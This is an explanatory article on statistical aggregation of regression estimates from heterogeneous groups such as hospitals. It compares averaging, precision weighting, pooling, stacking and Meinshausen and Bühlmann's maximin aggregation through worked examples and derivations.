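# Averaging versus worst-case aggregation of estimates from different data groups

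## What are the groups, the estimates and the shifts?

Data for a prediction problem often come from several sources, such as different hospitals, regions or years. An analyst can fit one model to all of the data, or fit a model to each part and then combine the fits into a single model for use everywhere. Statisticians call the combining step aggregation and usually do it by averaging. *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015) proposed instead to look for the single model that does as well as possible in the part of the data where it performs worst. Both aims lead to the same model if every part follows the same pattern, but they can lead to different models if, say, use of a drug goes with a higher risk of death in one hospital and is unrelated to that risk in another.

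### A model for each hospital

A group is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. Other authors call it an "environment", "source", "domain" or "site". *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases on three continents, and each database is a group. One of its tasks is to predict the logarithm of a patient's creatinine level 24 hours ahead. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

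Analysts have some choice in how they divide data into groups. The American eICU database covers more than 200 hospitals, and Londschien and colleagues mostly treat it as one group. Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, treat each hospital as a separate group.

Suppose now that every hospital predicts the same outcome Y from the same input variables X (heart rate, age, earlier blood tests), and that the relationship is linear:

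Y = X·b_g + noise, for groups g = 1, …, G.

The vector b_g holds one coefficient per input, which is the change in the expected outcome when that input rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The subscript g means that coefficients can differ between hospitals, but all patients within a hospital share them. The noise has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the inputs. Analysts usually subtract the mean from every variable first, so that predicting zero means predicting the average. For most of their theory, Meinshausen and Bühlmann also assume that the inputs follow the same distribution in every group, which is often false for real hospitals.

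Each hospital estimates its true coefficients, b_g, from its own patients, using least squares or another regression method. The result is called the group estimate. Two hospitals with identical true coefficients will still get somewhat different estimates, because each has a finite sample.

Fitting each group separately can also be faster. Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2018), in *Magging*, point out that the fits can run in parallel, and that if the computation needed to fit n observations grows like n^α, splitting them into G equal groups divides the total computation by G^(α−1). If it grows like n², for example, using ten groups takes a tenth of the computation.

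The main alternative is the pooled fit, a single model fitted to all the patients without the hospital labels. Pooling is common. Zhang and colleagues cite a review in which 39 of 50 multicentre studies of cardiovascular risk ignored the grouping in their statistical analysis.

### Weighted averages as a picture

A convex combination of group estimates is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. With two inputs, each hospital's coefficients can be plotted as a point. If hospital A is at (1, 3) and hospital B is at (1, 1), every convex combination lies on the straight segment between them. Equal weights give the midpoint, (1, 2). A weight of one quarter on A and three quarters on B gives (1, 1.5). No convex combination gives (1, 0), which lies beyond B's end of the segment, or any point with a first coefficient other than 1, since that coefficient is 1 for both hospitals.

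The points that such weights can reach form the convex hull of the estimates. For two hospitals, the hull is the segment between their estimates, and for three it is normally a filled triangle. For many hospitals, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around pins in a board, with one pin for each estimate. A hospital whose estimate lies inside the hull of the others does not enlarge it. Mean aggregation uses equal weights and maximin aggregation uses weights that depend on where the estimates lie, but both pick a point from this hull.

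### Explained variance

Comparing candidate points takes a score. Plain squared error has a drawback here: a hospital with erratic patients shows large errors under any model, good or bad. Explained variance avoids this by measuring how far a model reduces squared error compared with always predicting zero. For a candidate coefficient vector β it is

V = E[Y²] − E[(Y − X·β)²].

Substitute Y = X·b + noise, where b is the group's true coefficient vector. The variance of the noise appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

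V = 2βᵀΣb − βᵀΣβ.

Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The term 2βᵀΣb is large when the predictions rise and fall with the true signal. The term βᵀΣβ is the variance of the predictions, and it lowers V whether or not they are accurate. V is in squared units of the outcome, not a percentage. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use the same quantity for nonlinear models and call it the "reward".

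For a single input with variance 1, V = 2βb − β². Suppose the true coefficient b is 3 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B (the second coordinates from the picture above). The candidate β = 2 has an explained variance of 2·2·3 − 2² = 8 in A and 2·2·1 − 2² = 0 in B. Other candidates have these values:

| Candidate β | V in hospital A (b = 3) | V in hospital B (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | −3 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
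| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient that is exactly right for hospital A does worse in B than no model at all, even though the effect has the same sign in both. In general, V is positive only when β lies between zero and 2b. Using half the true coefficient loses a quarter of the variance that the input could explain, using double loses all of it, and anything larger does worse than no model. Because of this asymmetry, a worst-case objective based on V tends to favour small coefficients.

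### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relationship

Hospitals can differ in who their patients are. This is covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X). Hospitals can also differ in how outcomes depend on what the hospital measures. This is conditional shift, a change in the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X). In the linear model, covariate shift can change Σ, and a change in b_g is a conditional shift.

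Intensive care stays at one Boston hospital show a small covariate shift between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) reports that mean heart rate went from 84.9 to 83.9 beats per minute and the standard deviation of respiratory rate fell from 5.7 to 4.2 breaths per minute. The comparison doesn't include outcomes, so it cannot show whether the relationship between vital signs and outcomes also changed. The paper calls this shift "concept drift", a term that other papers reserve for conditional shift. Terminology is generally inconsistent. Wang and colleagues call a change in P(Y | X) "posterior drift", and others call it "concept shift".

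Londschien and colleagues illustrate conditional shift with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs' effect on blood pressure should be much the same everywhere. But doctors give them to very sick patients, so their use is associated with higher mortality, and the strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. A new prescribing policy can therefore change the coefficient on vasopressor use even if the drugs work exactly as before.

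The two shifts are harder to tell apart when the linear model is only an approximation. *Distinguishing case-mix from context heterogeneity in prognostic regression model synthesis settings* (Behrens, Nolde and colleagues, 2026) explains how fitted coefficients can differ between sites that share one underlying relationship. Suppose the outcome is the square of a single input at every hospital. A linear fit will have a slope of 2 at a hospital where patients' input values are spread symmetrically around 1, and a slope of 6 where they are spread symmetrically around 3. An analyst who sees only the slopes would wrongly diagnose a conditional shift. The paper also warns that unmeasured differences between patients can look like effects of the site.

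A change in an unmeasured variable can also shift the inputs and outcomes together. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) simulates groups that differ in the mean of a hidden variable affecting both the input and the outcome. The outcome rises with the input within each group, but the regression on the pooled data slopes downward, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Any convex combination of the within-group slopes would be positive, so it would at least have the right sign. Averaging group estimates can therefore give a very different answer from pooling the data.

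*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that conditional shift was the most prevalent kind in a testbed of natural shifts across five tabular datasets. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) examined 680 studies from 65 sites in two replication projects, where laboratories ran the same social science experiments as faithfully as they could. Prediction intervals that allowed only for covariate shift still missed the results at other sites too often, though on a standardised scale the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. This last finding probably does not carry over to hospitals, which do not try to copy one another, and the paper limits it to settings like the ones it studied. For medical data it seems safer to expect b_g to vary.

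### How a signal can be unstable

In the linear model, a signal is the contribution of one input or of a fixed combination of inputs. A signal is stable if its coefficient is the same in every group.

An input may have a coefficient of zero in some groups, meaning that the hospital records it but it does not help to predict the outcome once the other inputs are known. This differs from an input that the hospital never measured. Two of the databases that Londschien and colleagues used, both Chinese, have only sparse measurements of mean arterial pressure, but that does not indicate whether blood pressure matters for the patients.

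A signal may instead vary in strength while keeping its direction, as with the coefficients 3 and 1 in the table, or it may change sign, so that a high value is bad news in one hospital and good news in another. Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate several of these cases with one two-input example. The first coefficient is always 1, and the second varies uniformly between −4 and 6. The second signal is therefore sometimes strong, sometimes nearly absent and sometimes reversed, but its average coefficient is also 1, the same as that of the stable signal.

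When coefficients drift over time, the order of the data matters. A coefficient may weaken, vanish or reverse, but last month's value is a better guide to next month's than a value from ten years ago. The groups are then usually blocks of consecutive observations. To forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate, Meinshausen and Bühlmann cut their training data into three equal blocks, a division they call rather arbitrary. Coefficients can also jump. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), on predicting suicide risk from hospital records, tests its method on simulated data with 100 inputs and 15 time periods, in which the coefficients both evolve gradually and shift abruptly. If a jump falls inside a block, that block's estimate mixes the coefficients from before and after the jump and may describe neither period.

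### Familiar hospitals, new hospitals and the choice of aim

Predicting for the next patient in a hospital that supplied training data differs from predicting in a new hospital, because only the first hospital has past outcomes from which to estimate its own b_g. Zhang and colleagues split the expected squared error in a new hospital into three parts: error in estimating the average coefficients, the new hospital's departure from that average, and noise in individual patients. Better estimation from the old hospitals reduces only the first part.

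In Zhang and colleagues' eICU analysis, a model of the logarithm of length of stay, with a separate baseline for each of ten training hospitals, had a mean squared error of 0.2007 on further patients from those hospitals and 0.5319 on patients from twenty hospitals not used in training. This comparison is rough and overstates the usual increase in error at new hospitals, because they deliberately chose the twenty hospitals whose average stays were most atypical. They also caution that the two figures do not measure the same quantity.

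A small amount of local data can make a model trained elsewhere unnecessary. Londschien and colleagues found this for a Chinese children's hospital, the most unusual of the nine databases, where a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients predicted creatinine as well as models trained elsewhere. A combined model matters most where local outcome data are scarce or do not exist yet.

Whoever builds that model must choose whether to maximize the average of V_g(β) over the groups or the smallest V_g(β), where V_g(β) is the variance that the coefficient vector β explains in group g. Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the vector that maximizes the smallest V_g(β) the maximin effect. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) states the same choice in terms of risk, which can be squared error, negative explained variance or regret (error beyond that of the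 best available model for the group).

An average can weight each patient equally, as a pooled fit does, or each hospital equally, as mean aggregation does. In the one-input example, weighting A and B equally gives β = 2. If B had nine times as many patients as A, pooling would give β = 1.2.

With the hospitals weighted equally, β = 2 gives the highest average explained variance, 4, but explains none of the variance in hospital B. Choosing β = 1 lowers the average to 3 and hospital A's explained variance from 8 to 5, but raises hospital B's from 0 to 1. No other single coefficient gives these two hospitals a higher worst result. Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommend maximizing the worst result when future data may not have the same mix of coefficients as the training data.

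## How do averaging and maximin aggregation choose their weights?

An analyst who wants the best average result across the hospitals and one who wants the best worst-case result can start from the same group estimates. They differ only in how they weight those estimates. Suppose two hospitals record two uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, so Σ is the identity matrix. Hospital A has the coefficients (1, 3), as in the earlier picture. Hospital B now has (1, 0), so the second input has a large effect in A and none in B.

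### Equal weights

Mean aggregation gives each of the G group estimates the weight 1/G. For hospitals A and B, the result is (1, 1.5). The best-known use is bagging, which fits the same kind of model to many random resamples of one dataset and averages the results.

The case for equal weights is clearest when all the groups share the same true coefficients. If each of G groups estimates a coefficient with an independent error of mean zero and variance v, the error of the average is the sum of the G errors divided by G. The sum has variance Gv because the errors are independent, and dividing it by G divides its variance by G², so the average has variance v/G. Averaging the estimates from ten equally large hospitals therefore cuts the variance to a tenth of a single hospital's, and the typical error to about a third.

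Rosenblatt and Nadler (2014), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, compared averaging with a single fit to all the data when the data are split at random among m machines. They proved that if the number of coefficients stays fixed, the ratio of the two methods' errors tends to 1 as the number of observations per machine grows. Averaging does not reduce bias, however, because errors shared by all the fits remain in their average. The leading bias term of the averaged estimate is m times that of the single fit, since each machine has only 1/m of the data. In their simulations this bias hardly mattered for linear models with plenty of data, but nonlinear models could lose considerable accuracy.

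The loss also grows with the number of inputs. *Distributed linear regression by averaging* (Dobriban and Sheng, 2018) derives its size for n observations, p inputs and k parts when n and p are both large. The squared error of the pooled coefficients is (n − kp)/(n − p) times that of the best weighted average. With 10,000 patients, 100 inputs and 10 hospitals, this ratio is 0.91. With 50 hospitals it is 0.51, so averaging roughly doubles the squared error in the coefficients. Averaging increases prediction error far less, because most of the error in predicting a new patient is noise that no model can remove. Even with 50 hospitals, the pooled fit's prediction error is 99% of the weighted average's. The formula breaks down as kp approaches n, when each hospital has barely more patients than inputs.

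Analysts sometimes accept the loss because the hospitals cannot share patient records, and sometimes because separate fits take less computation. If a fit to n observations takes time proportional to n^α, the G smaller fits take time proportional to G·(n/G)^α in total, which is less by the factor of G^(α−1) mentioned earlier. The saving is large for kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting smooth nonlinear functions whose standard implementation takes time proportional to n³. Splitting the data into ten parts cuts the total time to a hundredth. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2013) proved in *Divide and Conquer Kernel Ridge Regression* that the averaged fit still attains the best possible rate of convergence if the number of parts is not too large. Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients to reduce noise, and the analyst must set the penalty as if each part held all the data. This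 penalty is too light for a part on its own, so each fit is noisy but has little bias, and averaging the fits reduces the noise.

All of this assumes that the groups are alike. If their coefficients differ, the mean of the estimates no longer aims at any one hospital's coefficients, but it still has a well-defined target. Write b̄ for the mean of the true coefficient vectors. If the groups share Σ, the average explained variance of a candidate β is

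2βᵀΣb̄ − βᵀΣβ = b̄ᵀΣb̄ − (β − b̄)ᵀΣ(β − b̄).

The last term is a squared distance between β and b̄, so the expression is largest at β = b̄. Mean aggregation is therefore the right rule for someone who wants the highest average explained variance over equally weighted groups. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that minimizing the average squared error leads to the same coefficients. The two scores differ only by each hospital's baseline, E[Y²], which does not depend on β. (The baselines do matter for a worst case, where they can change which hospital counts as worst.)

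### Weights from size and precision

Equal weights are inefficient when some hospitals have far more data than others. Suppose A and B had the same true coefficients, but A had nine times as many patients, so its estimate of a coefficient had a standard error of 0.1 and B's had 0.3. The plain average would have a variance of (0.1² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.025, which is higher than the variance of A's estimate alone, 0.01.

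The standard remedy in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies, is to weight each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. This minimizes the variance of the weighted average, which for independent estimates is the sum of w_g²v_g, where w_g is the weight and v_g the variance of estimate g. Here the precision weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the hospitals' shares of the patients, and the variance falls to 0.009. According to *Applications of simple and accessible methods for meta-analysis involving rare events*, this fixed-effect method gives the most precise combined estimate. For a vector of coefficients, Dobriban and Sheng use one weight per group, inversely proportional to the total variance of that group's coefficients.

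The name "fixed effect" refers to the assumption that all the studies estimate the same quantity. The handbook of Cochrane, a network that prepares reviews of medical evidence, contrasts it with random-effects meta-analysis, in which the true effects follow a distribution across studies. Random-effects weights are proportional to 1/(v_g + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. If τ² were 0.15 in the example, the weights would change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. As τ² grows, the weights approach equality. So precision weighting approaches mean aggregation when hospitals differ from one another by much more than the noise in their estimates.

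Precision measures how well a hospital has estimated its own coefficients, not whether those coefficients hold elsewhere. If the true coefficients are (1, 3) in hospital A and (1, 0) in hospital B, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (1, 2.7), which is close to A's model and has an explained variance of −6.29 in B.

The pooled fit has implicit weights as well. In least squares, the pooled coefficients equal

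(sum of X_gᵀX_g)⁻¹ · (sum of X_gᵀX_g·θ̂_g),

where X_g holds the inputs of group g, with one row per patient, and θ̂_g is the group estimate. If the inputs have the same covariance matrix everywhere, X_gᵀX_g is roughly the number of patients times Σ. Σ then cancels, and each group's weight is its share of the patients. If the covariance matrices differ, the weights are themselves matrices, and the result can leave the convex hull. Suppose that A and B are equally large and that the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 in A but are still uncorrelated in B. The pooled coefficients are then (1.4, 1.4), although the first coefficient is 1 in both hospitals. The pooled model has to put too little weight on the second input for hospital A, and extra weight on the correlated first input makes up for part of that.

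Pooling gives more precise estimates when the groups are alike. *Evaluating Multi-Ancestry Genome-Wide Association Methods*, on studies that search for genetic variants linked to a trait, compares a pooled fit with a precision-weighted average of fits from separate populations. The separate fits use only the variation in the input within each population, while the pooled fit also uses the differences between populations. If half of the input's variation lies between populations, the averaged estimate has twice the variance of the pooled one. But those differences help only if the populations would have the same outcomes at the same input values. They bias the pooled estimate when an unmeasured variable shifts inputs and outcomes together, as in the Simpson's paradox simulation of Reddy and colleagues.

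### Weights learned from the outcome

An analyst can also choose the weights that best predict the outcome, rather than fixing them in advance. This is called stacking, and Bühlmann and Meinshausen trace it to papers by David Wolpert and Leo Breiman in the 1990s. Let Ŷ(g) be the predictions of group g's model for all n patients. Stacking chooses the weights that minimize the squared distance between the actual outcomes Y and the weighted sum of the Ŷ(g). The analyst may require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, only to be non-negative, or only to have a limited total size. If the weights don't have to sum to one, stacking can also shrink or enlarge the combined model, which is then no longer confined to the hull.

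Testing a model on the patients used to fit it tends to overstate its performance. Stacking therefore needs either fresh data or a leave-out scheme, in which the prediction for each patient comes from a model fitted without that patient. Theorists study how close stacking's learned weights come to the best weights in the allowed set. For example, *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* (2026) derives optimal rates for convex and for unrestricted linear weights.

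Weights learned from outcomes account for differences between hospitals only in a limited sense, because the squared distance counts every patient equally. In the example of A and B, suppose the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and a share π of the patients comes from A. With a weight w on A, the combined coefficients are (1, 3w), and the expected squared error, apart from noise, is 9π(1 − w)² + 9(1 − π)w². This is smallest at w = π. With large samples, stacking therefore gives the same result as the pooled fit in this example, but takes more work. Bühlmann and Meinshausen object more generally that it is unclear why every observation should count the same when the data are inhomogeneous.

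If the outcomes instead come from the hospital where the model will be used, stacking estimates the point of the hull closest to that hospital's own coefficients, which requires estimating only G weights instead of p coefficients. None of the other rules can do this, and stacking is probably the better choice wherever there are enough local outcomes to estimate the weights.

### From the worst group to the closest point

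The maximin effect is the coefficient vector β that maximizes the smallest V_g(β). Finding it directly means maximizing a function of p coefficients that has kinks where the worst hospital changes. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed that this problem has a much simpler solution. The derivation assumes that the groups share Σ and that Σ has full rank, meaning that no input is an exact linear combination of the others.

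It begins by replacing the groups with their convex hull. For a fixed β, the explained variance in a group with coefficients b is 2βᵀΣb − βᵀΣβ. The vector b appears only in the first term, and linearly. So if a third hospital had coefficients halfway between those of A and B, the explained variance there would be halfway between its values in A and B. An average of several numbers is never below the smallest of them, which means that no point of the hull can be worse for β than the worst group. Writing H for the hull,

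min over groups of V_g(β) = min over b in H of (2βᵀΣb − βᵀΣβ).

Now think of the problem as a game. The analyst announces a β, and an adversary who knows it picks the b in H for which β does worst. Suppose that they swap turns, so that the adversary has to pick b first. The analyst's best reply is easy to find, because

2βᵀΣb − βᵀΣβ = bᵀΣb − (β − b)ᵀΣ(β − b),

which is largest when β = b and then equals bᵀΣb. The adversary, foreseeing this reply, picks the b in H with the smallest bᵀΣb.

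Does the swap change the result? Moving second is an advantage, so in general the analyst could do better in the swapped game than in the original. Here the two games have the same value, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove it directly. Let b* be the point of H with the smallest bᵀΣb, and let b be any other point of H. The segment from b* to b lies inside the hull, so a small step along it cannot reduce bᵀΣb. Taking the derivative at the start of the step gives 2b*ᵀΣ(b − b*) ≥ 0, or b*ᵀΣb ≥ b*ᵀΣb*. The explained variance of b* in a group with coefficients b is therefore

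2b*ᵀΣb − b*ᵀΣb* ≥ b*ᵀΣb*.

This holds for every b in the hull, so b* guarantees at least b*ᵀΣb*. No other β can guarantee as much. Since b* is itself in the hull, the adversary can always choose it, and against b* any β other than b* explains less than b*ᵀΣb*. This proves their Theorem 1:

b_maximin = the point b of H that minimizes bᵀΣb.

The quantity bᵀΣb is the squared distance from b to the origin, measured with Σ, and also the variance of the predictions X·b. The maximin effect is thus the convex combination of the groups' coefficients whose predictions vary least. If the convex hull of the coefficients contains the origin, the maximin effect is zero, and no linear model can guarantee a positive explained variance in every group.

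The proof also shows that the explained variance the maximin effect guarantees in the worst case equals the variance of its predictions. *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data* (Guo, 2020) states this in a more general version of the theorem. Every group with a positive weight has this same explained variance, because the weighted average of b*ᵀΣb_g over the groups is b*ᵀΣb* and no group is below that value, so no group with a positive weight can be above it. Groups with zero weight can have a higher explained variance but not a lower one.

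Meinshausen and Bühlmann also describe the maximin effect as the coefficient vector whose predictions vary most, among all those whose predictions are not negatively correlated with the remaining errors in any group. This description makes the rule's caution easier to see, because a negative correlation would mean that the model overshoots, with predictions that are too high when they are high and too low when they are low. The mean (1, 1.5) overshoots in hospital B, where the second coefficient should be 0.

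### Computing the weights

In practice, the true coefficients are unknown, and maximin aggregation puts the group estimates in their place. Bühlmann and Meinshausen call the method magging, short for maximin aggregating. It has four steps:

1. Fit a model in each group, using only that group's data.
2. Apply all G models to a common set of inputs and form a G-by-G matrix Γ. The entry in row k and column l is the average product of the predictions of models k and l. For linear models it equals θ̂_kᵀΣ̂θ̂_l, where Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the inputs.
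3. Find the weights w that minimize wᵀΓw, subject to being non-negative and summing to one.
4. Combine the group estimates with these weights.

The quantity wᵀΓw is the average square of the combined prediction, as multiplying out the square shows, and is the estimated version of bᵀΣb. Step 3 is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Its size depends only on the number of groups, so fifty hospitals give a matrix with 1,275 distinct entries whether each has a thousand patients or a million. Bühlmann and Meinshausen compute the weights in a few lines of the statistical language R. If Γ is singular, as when two groups have identical fits, several sets of weights can give the same minimum, and they choose the set with the smallest sum of squares.

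For two groups no solver is necessary. Guo gives the weight on group 1 as

w₁ = (Γ₂₂ − Γ₁₂)/(Γ₁₁ + Γ₂₂ − 2Γ₁₂),

replaced by 0 if it is negative and by 1 if it exceeds 1. For hospitals A and B, Γ₁₁ = 1² + 3² = 10, Γ₂₂ = 1 and Γ₁₂ = 1·1 + 3·0 = 1. The weight on A is (1 − 1)/(10 + 1 − 2) = 0, so the maximin effect is B's own coefficient vector, (1, 0).

The maximin effect depends on Σ as well as on the coefficients. If the two inputs have a correlation of −0.5 in both hospitals, then Γ₁₁ = 7, Γ₂₂ = 1 and Γ₁₂ = −0.5. The weight on A rises to 1/6, and the maximin effect becomes (1, 0.5), with an explained variance of 0.75 in each hospital. The earlier answer, (1, 0), would now have an explained variance of −2 in A. It predicts in the wrong direction there because a high value of the first input tends to come with a low value of the second, whose coefficient in A is three times as large. An R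 function by Lund, Stephens and colleagues, in *Maximin Aggregation*, computes the combined coefficients from a matrix of group estimates alone, so it has to measure distance as if Σ were the identity. If the inputs are correlated or on different scales, the user should transform the coefficients first.

*Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* (2015) describes the algorithm as a plug-in method, meaning that it computes the maximin effect as if the estimates were the true values. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's original estimator instead searches over all p coefficients at once for the β that maximizes the smallest explained variance across groups in the data, with a penalty on large coefficients. *Soft Maximin Estimation for Heterogeneous Data* (2018) replaces the hard minimum with a smooth function that gives more weight to groups with less explained variance.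 A tuning parameter moves the result between mean aggregation and the strict worst case. The paper also found that magging is easy to run in parallel but not always faster than the smooth method.

Steps 2 to 4 do not require linear models. Wang and colleagues proved a version of the closest-point theorem for any convex class of models, meaning a class that contains all weighted averages of its members, as long as it also contains every group's true model. Hospitals can then fit random forests or neural networks and average the predictions. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) uses the same swap of minimum and maximum for classification, where the outcome is a category. In an approximate version, the weights again come from a quadratic problem. Other worst-case criteria also lead to convex combinations, as Freni and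 colleagues note, though generally with different weights.

### Why the weights need no outcomes

The algorithm uses outcomes only in step 1. Stacking, which also aims to maximize predictive performance, needs outcomes to choose its weights. This rule does not, provided the true coefficients are known, because explained variance depends only on β, Σ and the group's coefficients. Estimated coefficients, however, contain errors that carry over into Γ, and outcomes can help correct it. Wang and colleagues fit a model on each half of a group's data, use the outcomes in the other half to estimate these errors, and correct Γ before computing the weights. Magging does not make this correction.

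Bühlmann and Meinshausen give an intuition for why it is sensible to make the predictions small. The weights sum to one, so no choice of weights can remove an effect that is the same in every group. In the example, every combination of A and B has a first coefficient of 1. The second coefficient can be anything from 0 to 3, and minimizing the variance of the predictions sets it to 0.

This means the analyst needs no leave-out scheme, and the hospitals can send their fitted models instead of patient records. Step 2 can also use inputs from patients whose outcomes are still unknown, including patients of the hospital that will use the model.

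The disadvantage is that maximin weighting treats a poor fit the same way as a weak signal. Suppose a small hospital uses the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and has so few patients that all its coefficients come out as zero. Its estimate is then the origin, so the closest point of the hull to the origin is the origin itself, and the combined model predicts zero for everyone, no matter how clear the signal is in the other hospitals. Precision weights would normally limit the influence of such a small hospital. Before trusting a maximin model that is close to zero, an analyst should check whether one badly estimated group is responsible.

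### What each rule costs

The table shows the explained variance V under several weightings of hospitals A and B, again with uncorrelated inputs. A linear model can explain a variance of at most 10 in A and 1 in B.

| Weights on A and B | Coefficients | V in A | V in B | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (by size, if A has nine times as many patients) | (1, 2.7) | 9.91 | −6.29 | 1.81 |
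| 0.5 and 0.5 (mean aggregation) | (1, 1.5) | 7.75 | −1.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (by size, if B has nine times as many patients) | (1, 0.3) | 2.71 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| 0 and 1 (maximin aggregation) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mean aggregation has the highest average explained variance, but doctors in hospital B would do better to ignore its predictions and assume that every patient is average. The first input has the same effect in both hospitals, and using it alone would give hospital B an explained variance of 1. The mean includes that effect in full, but it also adds half of A's second coefficient, which reduces the explained variance in B by more than 1.

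Maximin aggregation avoids this loss by raising the explained variance in hospital B from −1.25 to 1, but it lowers the explained variance in hospital A from 7.75 to 1. Which model does better on average in future depends on the mix of new hospitals. If a share q of them are like A and the rest like B, the mean has an average explained variance of 7.75q − 1.25(1 − q), which exceeds the maximin value of 1 when q is above one quarter.

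Giving A a weight of zero also makes the estimate of the shared first coefficient less precise, because it then comes from B's patients alone. If the hospitals are equally large and equally noisy, its variance is twice what it would be under mean aggregation. Each hospital has one weight for all its coefficients, so the analyst cannot discard A's second coefficient and keep its information about the first.

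Much of the explained variance that maximin gives up in A is due to its strict worst-case aim. For coefficients (1, t), the explained variance is 1 + 6t − t² in A and 1 − t² in B. A small increase in t from 0 therefore raises the explained variance in A much more than it lowers it in B. At t = 0.2, for example, it rises from 1 to 2.16 in A and falls from 1 to 0.96 in B. The maximin solution is still t = 0, because B is the worst hospital at t = 0.2 and a gain in A cannot offset a loss in B.

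## Which signals does each rule keep?

For hospitals A and B, maximin aggregation dropped the second input, which matters only in A, and kept the first, which has the same effect in both. Bühlmann and Meinshausen expect this in general. They write that magging eliminates inhomogeneous effects as far as possible and "just retains the common signals", whereas signals that shift over time or are missing from some groups easily distort mean aggregation. *Confidence Intervals for Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data* describes the maximin effect as leaving out effects "present in some groups but not in others".

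Maximin aggregation keeps a coefficient that is the same in every group, as any weighted average would. Removing all other signals would distinguish it from averaging, but it often keeps signals that some groups lack. It can even give a nonzero coefficient to an input whose effects in different groups cancel on average.

### Fifty recordings of one signal

Bühlmann and Meinshausen illustrate the claim with a simulation of 50 recordings, each a curve over time. All the recordings contain the same signal, a sum of two waves with fixed frequencies. Each also has random noise and seven waves of its own, with random phases and with frequencies drawn from a list of 100. Bühlmann and Meinshausen fit each recording by least squares, using a sine and a cosine at each of the 100 frequencies, which gives 200 coefficients. The fits remove most of the noise but keep each recording's own seven waves.

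They then plot the combined estimates next to the true common signal. The mean, which is identical to the pooled fit here, looks little like the common signal, while magging comes quite close. In the journal version, Bühlmann and Meinshausen add that magging keeps substantial weight only on low frequencies, where the common signal lies. The comparison is only visual, with no error values for any method.

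Each wave added in the simulation has a random phase, so it is as likely to be upside down as upright. The waves therefore average out over many recordings, and the mean would also approach the common signal eventually. Averaging 50 recordings reduces the variance of the added waves and the remaining noise to about a fiftieth of its value in a single recording. What is left would be as large as the common signal only if the waves and noise in a single recording had about fifty times the signal's variance. The simulation is therefore an extreme example if its mean really looks nothing like the common signal.

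Magging chooses the combination with the smallest variance, and it too has no special means of recognizing a common signal. Suppose the added waves were equally strong in every recording and no frequency occurred twice. Apart from noise, the variance of the combined curve would then be the variance of the common signal plus a constant times the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights minimize that sum, so magging would return the mean. Its advantage in the plots presumably has two sources. Fifty recordings contain 350 added waves on only 100 frequencies, so most frequencies recur, and magging can choose weights that make waves with opposite phases offset each other. If some recordings have weaker added waves than others, it can also give those recordings more weight.

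### One input variable

With a single input, the hull is the interval from the smallest coefficient to the largest, and the maximin effect is the point in that interval closest to zero. If all the coefficients have the same sign, the maximin effect is the coefficient closest to zero. If the signs differ, it is zero, because the interval contains zero.

So even a signal that every group shares survives only at the strength it has in the weakest group. One hospital where the signal is very weak can nearly erase it, and one where it is slightly reversed erases it completely. Suppose the input has variance 1 and its coefficient is 2 in nineteen hospitals and −0.1 in a twentieth. The maximin effect is zero, so it explains no variance in any hospital. The mean, 1.895, explains 3.99 of a possible 4 in each of the nineteen hospitals and −3.97 in the twentieth. Strictly speaking, the signal is not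 common to all twenty hospitals, so maximin removes it, as Bühlmann and Meinshausen promise, but many analysts would still want to keep it.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann extend the rule to several inputs, writing that the maximin effect is zero for effects that can take opposite signs. This is correct for their example, where the inputs are independent, the second coefficient is between −4 and 6, and the maximin effect is (1, 0).

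More generally, the one-input rule applies to each coefficient separately if the inputs are uncorrelated and the groups include every combination of the coefficients' extreme values. The hull is then a box, and its nearest point to the origin can be found one coordinate at a time. But if ten coefficients vary, covering every combination takes 1,024 groups. With only a few hospitals, the hull is much thinner, and its nearest point depends on all the coefficients together.

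### The same sign in every group

Guo states a result that needs no box. If an input's coefficient is non-zero and has the same sign in every group, its maximin coefficient cannot be zero. The proof takes one line. Write b_gj for the coefficient of input j in group g, and suppose that all of these are positive. Since the weights w_g are non-negative and sum to one,

sum of w_g·b_gj ≥ min over groups of b_gj > 0.

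The same argument applies to negative coefficients with the signs reversed. It doesn't depend on how the analyst chose the weights, so it holds for mean aggregation and precision weighting too. It can fail for the pooled fit, which may lie outside the convex hull of the group estimates.

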